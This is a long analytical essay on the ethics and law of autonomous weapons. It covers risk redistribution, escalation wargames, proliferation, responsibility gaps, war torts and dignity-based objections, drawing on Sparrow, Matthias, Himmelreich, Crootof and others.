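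The principle does not obviously extend to autonomous weapons, and Strawser thinks the objections to autonomy are strong enough to override it. A pilot who flies a drone overseas from a base in Nevada is already about as safe as an office worker, so removing that pilot saves no lives. But in Ukraine, drone pilots often work close to the front, and the enemy hunts them. A drone that needs no pilot could well save lives there. How strongly the principle supports autonomous weapons therefore depends on where the operator sits and whether an army could protect the operator in some other way, for example with a longer cable.

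Riesen tries to close the gap by counting psychological and moral risk as well as lethal risk. Drone crews suffer trauma and guilt even when nobody can shoot at them, and fewer crews would mean fewer people harmed in this way. Moral risk is the risk of becoming blameworthy. Riesen argues that spreading blame thinly over the engineers, testers and officials behind a weapon is better than loading it all on one young soldier, just as it is better for a hundred people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel a hundred. Riesen requires only that the weapons match the average performance of systems with a human in the loop.

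The point about trauma is fair, though armies could also reduce trauma by treating their crews better. The point about blame is doubtful. Riesen accepts that people may kill more readily when they share responsibility, but argues that this cannot affect a machine's behaviour. Shared responsibility can still affect the commander who decides how many machines to launch, where, and with what threshold.

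Protecting soldiers may also put civilians at greater risk. Olsthoorn notes that NATO lost nobody in the Kosovo war of 1999 while about 500 civilians died, and that flying lower would have made the bombing more accurate but more dangerous for the crews. Drones remove this trade-off because they can fly low and slowly without endangering a crew. Simpson and Müller (2015) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that the crucial moral question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, and that some autonomous weapons will. This standard is more demanding than Arkin's, since a weapon could reduce total deaths while moving most of the remaining danger onto civilians.

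### Attacks too fast for people

Sometimes a person cannot react fast enough to stop an attack. A missile flying at 900 metres a second covers 20 kilometres in 22 seconds. In that time a sailor would have to notice it, decide that it was hostile, choose a weapon and fire, perhaps with five more missiles on the way. If a captain has a duty to protect the crew and only a machine can react in time, the captain has a strong reason to let the machine fire. *Warfare*, a 2026 encyclopedia entry, gives the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, as examples of systems whose speed no human supervisor can match.

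This is the most convincing of the three arguments, but it covers the fewest weapons. The Phalanx protects a known place against objects already flying towards it, most of which have nobody inside. It doesn't search a town for something to attack. A commander who sends a drone to hunt for launchers at midnight has chosen the time, and could usually choose a slower method.

Speed also matters in attack. Sparrow observes that air combat can already depend on decisions pilots must make within seconds, and that eventually only autonomous weapons may react fast enough to survive it. But an air force that speeds up forces its rival to speed up too.

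### More strikes, and easier wars

Strawser's principle forbids means that make the world worse, so its supporters have to consider how autonomous weapons would affect war as a whole. Critics fear first of all that governments would fight more often. McMahan (2012) points out in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control* that citizens in a democracy may refuse to die, or to let their children die, for aims that do not seem worth it. Remote weapons appeal to leaders because they remove this obstacle.

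Riesen replies that the objection would count against every invention that made fighting safer, and that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be different. Sparrow, who takes the objection seriously, agrees that it also applies to remotely piloted weapons. Both kinds of weapon let a government strike without risking pilots' lives, but with autonomous weapons it could also strike more often without recruiting more pilots.

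Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that each strike would kill fewer civilians. Even if they are right, the total also depends on the number of strikes. For example, an air force that makes 1,000 strikes a year and kills an average of 0.4 civilians per strike kills 400 civilians a year. If autonomous weapons halved that rate to 0.2, the air force would kill 200 civilians a year with the same number of strikes, 400 with 2,000 strikes, and 600 with 3,000.

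There is some precedent for the pessimistic view. As Olsthoorn notes, critics point out that the United States used drones for targeted killings in Pakistan and Yemen, where it was not at war and where crewed aircraft were out of the question. The drones may have killed fewer civilians than bombers would have, but they killed more than if there had been no strikes. In a full-scale war, drones could reduce civilian deaths, because a drone strike may replace an artillery barrage that would have flattened the street. Autonomous weapons therefore seem most likely to save civilians in wars that countries would fight anyway.

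### Escalation between machines

Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with uncrewed boats programmed to return fire within two seconds. One boat's software misidentifies a flare as a missile launch, and the boat fires. A boat from the other navy fires back, nearby boats join in, and within a minute a dozen are sinking. Neither government ordered an attack, but each sees that the other's boats have fired and can't be sure it was an accident.

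Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, writing in Asia Times in 2026, warn that a sensor or computer error could turn a crisis into a war. *The Automation of Authority* (Phillips, 2021) raises a related question that has had less attention than conduct in battle. It is unclear how a weapon that starts hostilities without human oversight could satisfy the rules about who may start a war and for what reasons.

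The American research institute RAND explored the problem with a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues. Human players managed a conventional conflict with forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and chose how much autonomy to give their weapons. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed the autonomy settings to show how determined they were. This resembles throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken. It may frighten the other driver into swerving, but if it doesn't, nobody can prevent the crash. The researchers expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

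The game was exploratory, and one game can show that something is possible but not how often it would happen. Later evidence is mixed. In early 2023 CSIS ran crisis games as a randomised trial, varying what players knew about how far a rival power had adopted AI. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, different levels of AI capability had no observable effect on the strategies of the players, who kept combining diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. The result is mildly reassuring about human leaders, but the trial examined how people react to a rival's AI, not accidents between weapons that fire by themselves.

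Another game put large uncrewed American and Chinese forces into a crisis in the South China Sea, with a US carrier group supporting the Philippines. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the experts who played it concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its uncrewed vessels and aircraft even if China refused to. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, argued that the US would give up little by doing so, since it would probably program its machines that way anyway. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls for wargames that work more like experiments, with controlled variables and many repetitions. Without these, nobody can sensibly quantify the risk of accidental escalation.

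Uncrewed weapons may sometimes calm a crisis, because a government that loses one has no deaths to avenge. In 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the American crew for 11 days. When Russian pilots harassed an American drone until it crashed into the Black Sea in 2023, no crew was aboard to be killed or captured. This advantage comes from having no crew, so remotely piloted drones have it too.

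Supporters also argue that autonomous weapons would prevent wars by deterring attacks. In a separate study for the US Air Force, RAND warned that American deterrence would probably suffer if the country fell behind in new military technology. RAND also found that a single technology is rarely the main cause when deterrence fails, which suggests that autonomous weapons are unlikely to prevent or cause a war by themselves. In the 2020 wargame, crewed forces may have been better than uncrewed ones at deterring an enemy. That would make sense, because a government that puts its own sailors in the way of an attack shows that it is prepared to fight.

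### Who else gets them

An autonomous weapon needs only a drone, a small computer and software that anyone can copy, whereas a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large plants that inspectors can look for. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, argues that this difference makes the usual methods of arms control useless. It describes how Iran built up its drone programme despite decades of sanctions by sending scientists to Western universities and buying civilian components through front companies. Armed groups can now do much the same.

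It is not necessarily bad for weaker states to have these weapons. Ukraine is weaker than Russia, and cheap drones help it survive. Armed groups are more worrying, since many have no lawyers to review their weapons, do not test them, and have little interest in sparing civilians.

The worst case is a massacre carried out by very few people. A drone strike today takes three to six people, so a thousand simultaneous strikes would take 3,000 to 6,000, any of whom might talk, desert or refuse. If software flew the drones and chose the targets, a much smaller group could launch the same attack, and could set the software to target people of a certain age or in a certain kind of clothing. Unlike a large bomb, such a weapon would leave buildings standing and could spare the attackers' own supporters. A high error rate in identifying targets would do little to deter attackers who wanted to kill a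 crowd.

An attacker would still have to obtain explosives, fit them to a thousand drones, and move and launch the drones without attracting attention. Defenders might shoot many of them down, quite possibly with autonomous weapons of their own. No known attack has come near this scale, so the argument rests on what the technology would allow. Even so, a small chance of thousands of deaths could outweigh saving a modest number of civilian lives in ordinary battles, and Arkin's calculation omits that risk.

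Autonomous weapons would also remove the safeguard of soldiers who might refuse an order. Olsthoorn describes how the poet Robert Graves, fighting in the First World War, had an enemy soldier in his sights but did not shoot because the man was bathing. Arkin cites an American study of the Second World War in which only 15% of 400 men had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since questioned how its figures were gathered. Arkin presents the finding as a military weakness, but reluctance to kill is also one reason some people survive wars.

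Human soldiers are only a limited check on crimes in war. Some troops in Iraq would not have reported a comrade for killing an innocent person. Soldiers' ability to refuse orders probably matters most when a ruler tells an army to fire on its own people, because soldiers may have relatives in the crowd. Engineers could program a weapon to reject certain orders, but a ruler who controlled the engineers could have them remove that code.

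### "Somebody will build them anyway"

Many people think this debate comes too late. Jamming, the speed of combat and the cost of pilots all push armies towards autonomous weapons, and the parts are cheap. If one country holds back, they argue, its enemies will not, and it will have given up an advantage for nothing.

The prediction may well be correct, at least for some kinds of weapon, but it does not show what anyone ought to do. Schwarz and Dorsey reply in Asia Times that a state must follow international humanitarian law whatever its adversary does. If Russia sends drones to blow up petrol stations, Ukraine does not gain a right to blow up Russian petrol stations full of civilians. A weapon that nobody can direct at a military objective remains unlawful even if many countries own it.

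Still, an enemy's choices do change what a state needs to defend itself. A country facing drones it cannot jam must find another way to stop them. That could justify autonomous interceptors that shoot at drones, but it doesn't show that the country needs autonomous weapons that target people. Anyone who argues that an enemy's weapons make autonomous weapons necessary should have to say which ones.

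The argument is also weaker than its supporters think, even as an appeal to self-interest. Suppose that each of two rivals would rather have autonomous weapons whatever the other does, but both would be safer if neither had them. Both will build them and end up worse off. Sparrow sees this kind of competition as a reason for a treaty, which may be the only way to stop the weapons from spreading. Compliance would be hard to check, because an inspector could confirm that a drone's software waits for an operator's approval before it strikes, and the army could delete that step the same evening.

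## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people?

When a machine hurts someone, people usually blame its operator or its manufacturer. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, illustrates this with a candle. Someone who burns down their own house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it. In both cases, responsibility falls on whoever had control, which for Matthias means knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently.

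Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory do not fit this rule. Matthias imagines office lifts that adapt to the traffic by trial and error. One day they strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Nobody in the building told the lifts to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the software had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias calls such cases a *responsibility gap* because nobody had enough control over the machine to be fairly held responsible.

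Matthias thought society could no longer do without these machines and did not want to ban them. When an accident is nobody's fault, society already spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. That may be good enough when the harm is minor, such as a missed meeting, but it is harder to accept when a weapon kills a busload of people.

Developers can freeze a weapon's software before launch so that it does not change in flight. This narrows the responsibility gap but does not close it, because trained software can still behave in ways its developers did not expect in unfamiliar conditions.

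### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used such a gap to argue that some autonomous weapons would be wrong to use. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, run by sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not mistaken them for fighters, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, so who should be tried when an AI does it?

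Sparrow thinks an army fights justly only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes. Killing enemies without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. There is also a practical reason, which is that courts cannot punish war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute.

The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army took on the risk. The more a weapon can learn and choose for itself, the less its programmers can predict or control it. Sparrow compares holding them responsible to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

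Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, just as an officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely inaccurate. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions but don't determine them, and Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to punish the officer for the weapon's choice.

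Sparrow argues that the machine can't be held responsible either. In his view, punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that would leave us owing it something if it turned out to be innocent, and no foreseeable weapon could suffer like that. If one could, it would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, so there would be little point in sending it instead. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy has argued that criminal law could convict robots much as it convicts corporations. But a fine hurts a corporation because people own it, and a drone that dives onto its target is destroyed in the attack, so it can't be charged afterward.

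Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child can make decisions that a commander does not control, but is too young to be held responsible for them. A child assassin might be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height, but Sparrow would still object to using one. Sparrow expects intelligent weapons to remain too independent for their users to be held responsible for what they do, but not independent enough to be held responsible themselves.

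The argument covers fewer weapons than people often suppose. Sparrow's aircraft has something like motives, and he accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to artillery. A drone that compares heat and shape with a target profile has no reason of its own to kill prisoners. Only the weaker point, that the people who launch a weapon cannot foresee each strike, applies to today's weapons.

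### Answering for a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, replies that commanders do control the risk of a death, though not a particular death. Himmelreich says you control an outcome if you can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without the order. A commander who sends a drone to patrol a region controls whether the drone might bomb anything, but not whether it bombs one particular lorry, because in a slightly different situation it might have bombed another lorry or nothing.

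Two of Himmelreich's examples suggest that this much control is enough, though it sounds like very little. In one, a killer starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer is obviously responsible, despite having no control over which captive dies. In the other, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. Even if the decision was right, the head of the team has to explain why the risk was worth taking, and perhaps apologise. Himmelreich calls this being *answerable*, which does not imply being blameworthy.

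The rescue is the better comparison, because a commander may expect no civilian deaths, whereas the killer knows that someone will die. Himmelreich's reply works well against the claim that commanders lack control, but it leaves open whether they know enough. If the manufacturer has misled commanders, they control a risk without knowing how large it is. Commanders deciding whether to take a risk need statistics on how often the weapon goes wrong. Matthias thought statistics could not help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly does not guarantee against an error.

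Simpson and Müller use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. They accept that sometimes nobody is fully responsible for a killing. Their example is the murder of a British toddler by two ten-year-old boys in 1993, which they assume the boys' parents could not have foreseen. But nobody had armed those boys and sent them out. When the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda abducted children and made them fight, its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants were responsible for the killings that followed. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to a person or machine that is not competent to do it.

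This seems right, but it only covers weapons that are not good enough. If an army has tested a weapon thoroughly and has good reason to trust it, launching it is not negligent, but the weapon may still kill the wrong people.

### How many errors to allow

Simpson and Müller deal with that case by comparing weapons to bridges. If a bridge collapses because a driver took a seven-ton lorry over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge met a sensible standard and fell in a once-in-300-years flood, it may be nobody's fault.

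Simpson and Müller propose that public authorities set a *tolerance level*, the reliability that a weapon must achieve. The weapon would have to put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and at as little risk as the technology allows. Engineers would have to build to the tolerance level, and commanders would have to respect the weapon's limits. Anyone who failed in their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their part, nobody would be to blame for the remaining errors, which might be one civilian attacked for every hundred combatants.

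A safety standard for an autonomous weapon would have to specify where and when commanders may use it. Unlike a bridge, which stays in one place, a weapon can be used in many places, and its share of wrong strikes depends on what else is in the area. No authority can therefore certify "one civilian per hundred combatants" at the factory. It also matters who sets the standard, because people who use a bridge can vote out a government that lets bridges fall down, while the civilians under a drone usually live in another country and can't vote out the government using it.

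Simpson and Müller's scheme also leaves some deaths with nobody to blame. Sparrow accepts that blameless accidents happen in war, although his first premise seems to rule them out. He objects only to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. International law is even more permissive. Crootof (2022) points out in *War Torts* that it makes nobody liable for civilian harm that is lawful and unintended, however horrific. Autonomous weapons could make this existing gap much wider.

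### Blame, guilt and payment

"Responsible" can mean at least five things, and a person or government can be responsible in one sense without being responsible in the others.

| Form | Who bears it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Anyone involved | They acted wrongly, for example by taking an unjustified risk |
| Criminal guilt | An individual | They committed a crime with the required state of mind |
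| Command responsibility | A superior | Someone under their effective control committed a crime, they knew or had reason to know, and they failed to prevent or punish it |
| State responsibility | A state | Conduct that counts as the state's own broke international law |
| Compensation | Usually a state | Depends on the scheme, and need not involve fault |

Governments generally insist that people stay responsible. The United States says that commanders, operators and those who design or approve the weapons remain accountable, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* reports that in April 2026 the chair of the Geneva expert group called for "a responsible chain of command and control". These positions leave open whom a court should convict, and of what crime.

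The main obstacle to a conviction is the accused's state of mind. Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) explains that a war crime requires someone to act "wilfully", which usually means intentionally or recklessly. A reckless person accepts that something may happen without being certain that it will. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that the required state of mind is especially hard to prove when the weapon behaved unpredictably. So an autonomous weapon could kill everyone in a village without anybody having committed a war crime. Some accounts of meaningful human control require that a strike be traceable to a person, but that person would still not have committed a war crime if they had decided carefully and used a well-tested weapon.

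The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, appears to be even stricter. Unless another rule applies, the accused must have meant to cause the result or been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander who thought a mistake possible but unlikely might escape conviction.

Crootof shows why command responsibility fits badly when a weapon takes the place of the subordinate. A superior answers for failing to prevent or punish someone else's crime, but a machine cannot commit a crime or be punished. The superior must also have had some warning. Crootof quotes a question from Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) about whether one robot's unlawful act puts commanders on notice about that robot only, or about every robot with the same programming. Surely it should put them on notice about every such robot, since identical software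 is likely to repeat the mistake.

Some lawyers want a lower threshold for liability. Geoffrey Corn proposes "procurement responsibility", under which the officials who buy a weapon would answer for foreseeable failures in its review. Crootof objects that this amounts to punishing negligence, and that fatal accidents are so common in war that, if negligence were a war crime, every commander would be a criminal and the label would lose its force. But in 1921 a German court convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence after he passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill the wounded, and Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for negligent war crimes. Crootof's objection is convincing against punishing every careless act in battle, but weaker against a narrow offence for officials who approve a weapon without testing it, because they work away from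 combat and have months to decide.

### War torts

Crootof proposes relying less on criminal law. A *tort* is a civil wrong, such as causing a car crash, for which the wrongdoer owes compensation even if they committed no crime. Crootof defines a *war tort* as a serious violation of international humanitarian law for which a state is responsible, whether or not anyone is guilty of a crime. States already owe full reparation for their violations, and Crootof thinks the actions of an autonomous weapon should count as actions of the state that fields it.

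Crootof proposes *strict liability* for these weapons, meaning that the state pays even if everyone was careful. If liability depended on negligence, the victims would bear the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault. The state chose the weapon, can make it safer and can afford to pay. Having to pay might also discourage it from using the weapon too freely.

The Vincennes's downing of an Iranian airliner shows what happens without clear rules. The ship's Aegis combat system labelled the aircraft as a fighter jet, the crew fired despite data suggesting that it was no threat, and 290 people died. The United States offered the families compensation soon after the attack and settled in 1996 for $61.8 million, about $213,000 per victim. It never admitted fault, and nobody in the navy was publicly punished. Crootof suspects that states object less to paying compensation than to being called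 criminals. Between 2001 and early 2007, the United States also paid about $32 million to civilians harmed in Afghanistan and Iraq.

Compensation cannot do everything that punishment does. Human Rights Watch argues that convicting individuals deters others, gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty person condemned, and helps avoid collective blame. When a state pays, the money comes from taxpayers, most of whom had nothing to do with the strike. A rich government might also treat compensation as the price of using the weapon. And Russia seems very unlikely to pay the families in Zaporizhzhia unless a court can force it to.

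If strict liability applied only to autonomous weapons, a state could avoid it by claiming that its drone was semi-autonomous, and the boundary is vague enough to make such claims plausible. It would also be odd to guarantee compensation to people killed by software but not to people killed by a pilot's mistake. Crootof treats autonomous weapons as a test case for a wider system, which would remove that difference if states ever agreed to one.

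### A strike on a bus

Suppose an army sends an autonomous drone to destroy troop carriers on a country road, but it hits a civilian bus and kills 20 passengers. Who is responsible depends on why the drone hit the bus.

In the first version, the commander is reckless. Trials have shown that the software mistakes one bus in ten for a troop carrier, and the commander knows that 20 buses will use the road during the search. Waiting until the buses stop running would be safer, but the commander launches anyway. If the errors are independent, and no troop carrier comes along first, the chance that the drone attacks a bus is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

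The commander is clearly to blame. Crootof considers reckless deployment an easy case for criminal law, and even the Rome Statute's wording might not protect a commander who faced an 88% chance of hitting a bus. If only one bus had been due, the risk would have been 10%, and the defence could argue that the commander never thought it *would* happen. Command responsibility also applies because a person committed the crime, so a general who knew of the plan and let it go ahead could be guilty too. The state owes reparation. The remaining gap is mostly practical, since armies are often reluctant to prosecute their own officers.

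In the second version, the commander respected every limit, but the software had a defect. An update changed how it measures vehicles in heavy rain, and nobody repeated the trials in those conditions. The commander should explain the decision to launch but did nothing wrong. The developers who skipped the test and the officials who approved the update without asking for it are to blame. Unless one of them knew of the danger and ignored it, they were probably negligent rather than reckless, so a war crimes conviction is unlikely. The state should pay compensation, because checking a weapon before using it is a feasible precaution.

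All this assumes that investigators find the defect. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US defence institute, argues that AI can make accountability easier, because it can keep detailed records of the information it used and the options it rejected, whereas people under stress remember badly. That is true of a system at headquarters, but a drone that explodes on impact may destroy its records, and if it has no radio it cannot send them first. The army might then find it easiest to blame whoever launched the drone. But if the army learns of the defect, keeps flying the same software in the rain and hits another bus, that strike counts as reckless.

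In the third version, everyone has done their job well. The developers tested the drone in all weathers, the reviewers were thorough and the commander chose a quiet road. That evening the low sun, a wet windscreen and scaffolding on the roof together make the bus look like a troop carrier. Nobody could have predicted this, and nobody is guilty. If the army took every feasible precaution, the strike may have been lawful, in which case the state owes the families nothing under existing law. Strict liability would help them only if it covered honest mistakes as well as violations.

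A human pilot who made the same honest mistake would probably go unpunished too, so the gap in responsibility is not unique to machines. One difference is that a court can ask the pilot what they saw and disbelieve the answer.

Another difference is scale. Although nobody could foresee the scaffolding, someone planning many flights could foresee that similar things would happen. Suppose tests show that in approved conditions the drone attacks a civilian vehicle once in 2,000 flights. The commander of a single flight takes a 0.05% risk, but a ministry that plans 100,000 flights a month can expect about 50 such attacks in that time. The ministry controls that number in Himmelreich's sense, because it can order fewer flights or none. Its officials can therefore answer for having accepted it, and they are to blame if a safer weapon was available or if soldiers would have killed fewer civilians.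 But the families can hold them to account only if the ministry discloses the error rate.

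## Is it wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill?

Suppose a ministry publishes the error rate of its drones, which is lower than that of human pilots, and a named official answers for every death. Much of the case against autonomous weapons would be gone, but many people would still object. Imagine one of these drones finds an enemy soldier in a wood at night and kills him. He was fighting and had not surrendered, so a human pilot could lawfully have killed him too. Did the people who sent the drone wrong him by letting it decide to kill him?

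Philosophers call this kind of objection *deontological*, meaning it counts against an act even when the act would have the best results.

### Dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that nobody should take a human life without an informed and considered human judgement. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey explains in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019) that Asaro starts from the laws of war, which, unlike the rules of chess, need interpreting. For example, soldiers may attack a civilian who joins the fighting only if the civilian's actions would do enough harm, would do it directly, and are meant to help one side against the other. Asaro thinks justice requires a human to consider the evidence and the other ways of reading it. This argument has some merit. If a court convicted someone by running a program, and no judge looked at the case, the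 defendant could reasonably complain even if the verdict was correct.

Christof Heyns, a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, wrote about dignity in a 2013 report and in later articles. According to Sharkey, Heyns held that an autonomous weapon reduces its target to an object to be destroyed, with no chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity. He thought the people on whose behalf it kills lose dignity too, because they give up the chance to make a moral decision. Human Rights Watch similarly objects that algorithms "reduce people to data points". After a meeting with independent experts, the International Committee of the Red Cross took up the argument in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), writing that how a person dies matters as well as whether they die. This includes how someone reached the decision to kill.

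Critics reply that "dignity" is too vague to support a ban. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, calls it "an essentially open concept" that lets even fierce adversaries express agreement. This openness is useful when drafting a treaty, but it makes the concept awkward to argue from. Sharkey notes that writers use the word both for a worth that nobody can take away and for something that humiliation destroys.

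As Sharkey describes it, Birnbacher's solution ties dignity to a short list of individual rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation and the right to a minimum quality of life. On this account, a machine does not demean people simply by killing them. Birnbacher accepts that civilians who live under unpredictable weapons may feel a dread so intense that it violates their dignity, much as torture does. But remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread. Birnbacher worries less about soldiers, who know what war involves and may have been able to opt out, though conscripts usually can't.

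In the ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), Pop also finds that campaigners have not explained the connection well enough. Sharkey reports that Pop considers two meanings of dignity. If dignity is the value people have because they can make their own choices, any weapon that kills or injures them attacks it. If it is a high rank that everyone now shares, being killed by a lesser thing might be an insult. European nobles sentenced to death often expected a sword rather than a rope, so the idea that the manner of a death can insult someone is not absurd. But campaigners rarely make this argument, and it would also apply to death by an artillery shell.

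*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* argues that supporters of a ban would need to find a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapon has, and that is always inconsistent with human dignity. Nobody has found one that the supporters agree on. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* adds that imprecise weapons have left many people to die slowly and in agony, so a machine that killed instantly might violate dignity less.

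Sharkey, who supports a ban, concludes that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways but are not unique in this, and sensibly advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. Still, sharing a fault with other weapons does not excuse it. If napalm and autonomous drones both violate dignity, that may be a reason to object to both. The overlap shows only that removing the operator is not the whole problem.

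### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser looked for a firmer basis for the common aversion to these weapons. Strawser is not hostile to military technology, and he defends remotely piloted drones.

One argument against letting a machine decide to kill is that moral judgement can't be reduced to a list of rules. Even people who live by strict principles need sensitivity and imagination to see when a principle applies. If this is right, a machine that follows programmed instructions will sometimes get moral questions wrong, however good its sensors are.

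Purves and colleagues also argue that even if a machine one day got the answers right, perhaps by imitating good judges, it would still not act for the right reasons. On most accounts, acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. A soldier may hold fire *because* a child is in the way, while a drone's software would produce the same result without acting for that reason.

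It is not obvious why this should matter if the result is the same. Purves and colleagues compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier who follows every rule but is indifferent to other people's deaths. Most of us would be uneasy about sending such a person to war, and more uneasy about a government that recruited thousands of them. Purves and colleagues also imagine a racist who joins a just war to kill people of an ethnic group he hates, but kills only lawful targets. Many people would think he acts wrongly even though he breaks no rule.

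The racist is a poor comparison, because a machine has neither good nor bad reasons for killing. Two of the three philosophers later conceded this in a paper with Michael Skerker. They wrote that if most soldiers kill from evil motives, concern about motives would be a reason to welcome machines. The sociopath is a closer match, but part of our unease about him surely comes from a suspicion that he will break the rules once nobody is watching, and the example requires us to set that suspicion aside.

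Purves and colleagues think there is a strong reason against using autonomous weapons, but that other reasons could outweigh it, for instance if the machines behaved much better than soldiers. They consider a landmine with sensors good enough to tell soldiers from civilians. Their objection applies to this mine and not to an ordinary one, because only the mine with sensors selects whom to kill. They accept that it would still be better at sparing civilians. Ordinary mines maim children, so an objection that applies only to the safer mine can't be the most important thing to know about either.

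### Respect between combatants

In the later paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), Skerker, Purves and Jenkins ask why soldiers may kill each other at all. Their answer depends on the idea of ceding a right. For example, a tourist who obeys a foreign police officer has in effect given up a claim against certain kinds of interference, because the police could not otherwise protect anyone. The tourist never explicitly agreed to this, but the duty to support just institutions is enough to cede the claim.

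Skerker and colleagues think that something similar happens in war. People who enlist take on a role in which they give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war. Those enemy soldiers give up the same right in return, so each side can fight for its country without wronging the soldiers it kills. A soldier keeps this right against everyone else, so a civilian who shoots him still wrongs him.

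People can cede such a right only to someone capable of having duties, and machines can't have duties. Someone with duties must understand moral rules as moral rules, rather than as conventions like those for matching shirts and ties, and must grasp what a life is worth. Skerker and colleagues argue that adults learn this partly from their own case. They know they will die, they care about their own plans, and they realise that other people's lives matter to them in the same way. A machine without fears or desires can't make this comparison. For the same reason, soldiers do not cede their rights to trained dogs or to children.

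Nor can an officer pass the permission on to a machine. A client who lets an accountant read her financial papers hasn't allowed the accountant to send them to another firm. Similarly, the soldier in the wood permitted enemy soldiers to attack him, but they had no right to transfer that permission to a drone. On this view, he could resent the officer who sent the drone, although he would have no complaint against a human pilot who attacked him.

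The argument is ingenious, and it makes clear who is wronged and how, which the appeal to dignity often fails to do. But it rests on the disputed doctrine of the *moral equality of combatants*, under which soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other, whichever side's cause is just. Michael Walzer defended the doctrine in *Just and Unjust Wars*. *Killing in war and the moral equality thesis* explains that McMahan rejects it because he thinks killing for an immoral purpose cannot be justified. If McMahan is right, invading soldiers may lose their protection because they are taking part in an unjust attack, rather than because they ceded anything to the defenders. It might then make no difference whether the defenders use a rifle or an autonomous weapon.

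Skerker and colleagues offer their argument mainly as an explanation of why many people find these weapons grotesque. They set aside the harder case of conscripts and take no position on whether the wrong outweighs the benefits. One of them does not share the feeling that being killed by a robot is worse than being killed by a terrorist.

### Shells do not deliberate either

An artillery crew that shells a wood may not know how many people are in it, and the shell cannot weigh the value of their lives. Yet few people think lawful shelling wrongs enemy soldiers in some special way. Anyone who objects to autonomous drones on principle has to explain how they differ from artillery.

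Skerker and colleagues answer that the soldier who fires a gun does the targeting, not the gun. They extend this to a missile officer on a submarine, who never sees the people he kills but still chooses the target and can think about the seriousness of what he is doing. They argue that with an autonomous weapon, nobody both chooses the target and thinks about the seriousness of the act.

An obvious reply is that the decision belongs to whoever launches the weapon. The philosopher Michael Robillard has argued that these machines make no real decisions and only carry out conditional orders that people wrote in advance. The commander who sends a drone after rocket launchers can have good reasons, such as protecting a town, and can know that people will die. Heyns (2017) accepted that humans remain part of the wider decision-making process even when a computer determines whom to attack and when.

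Skerker and colleagues largely concede that a machine too simple to follow the moral rules of war is merely the means by which a person kills. Their argument is about future machines that could apply those rules at least as well as soldiers do. It therefore does not cover the drones armies have now, which compare heat and shape with a target profile. It also has the strange implication that an army could avoid disrespecting its enemies by using less sophisticated software.

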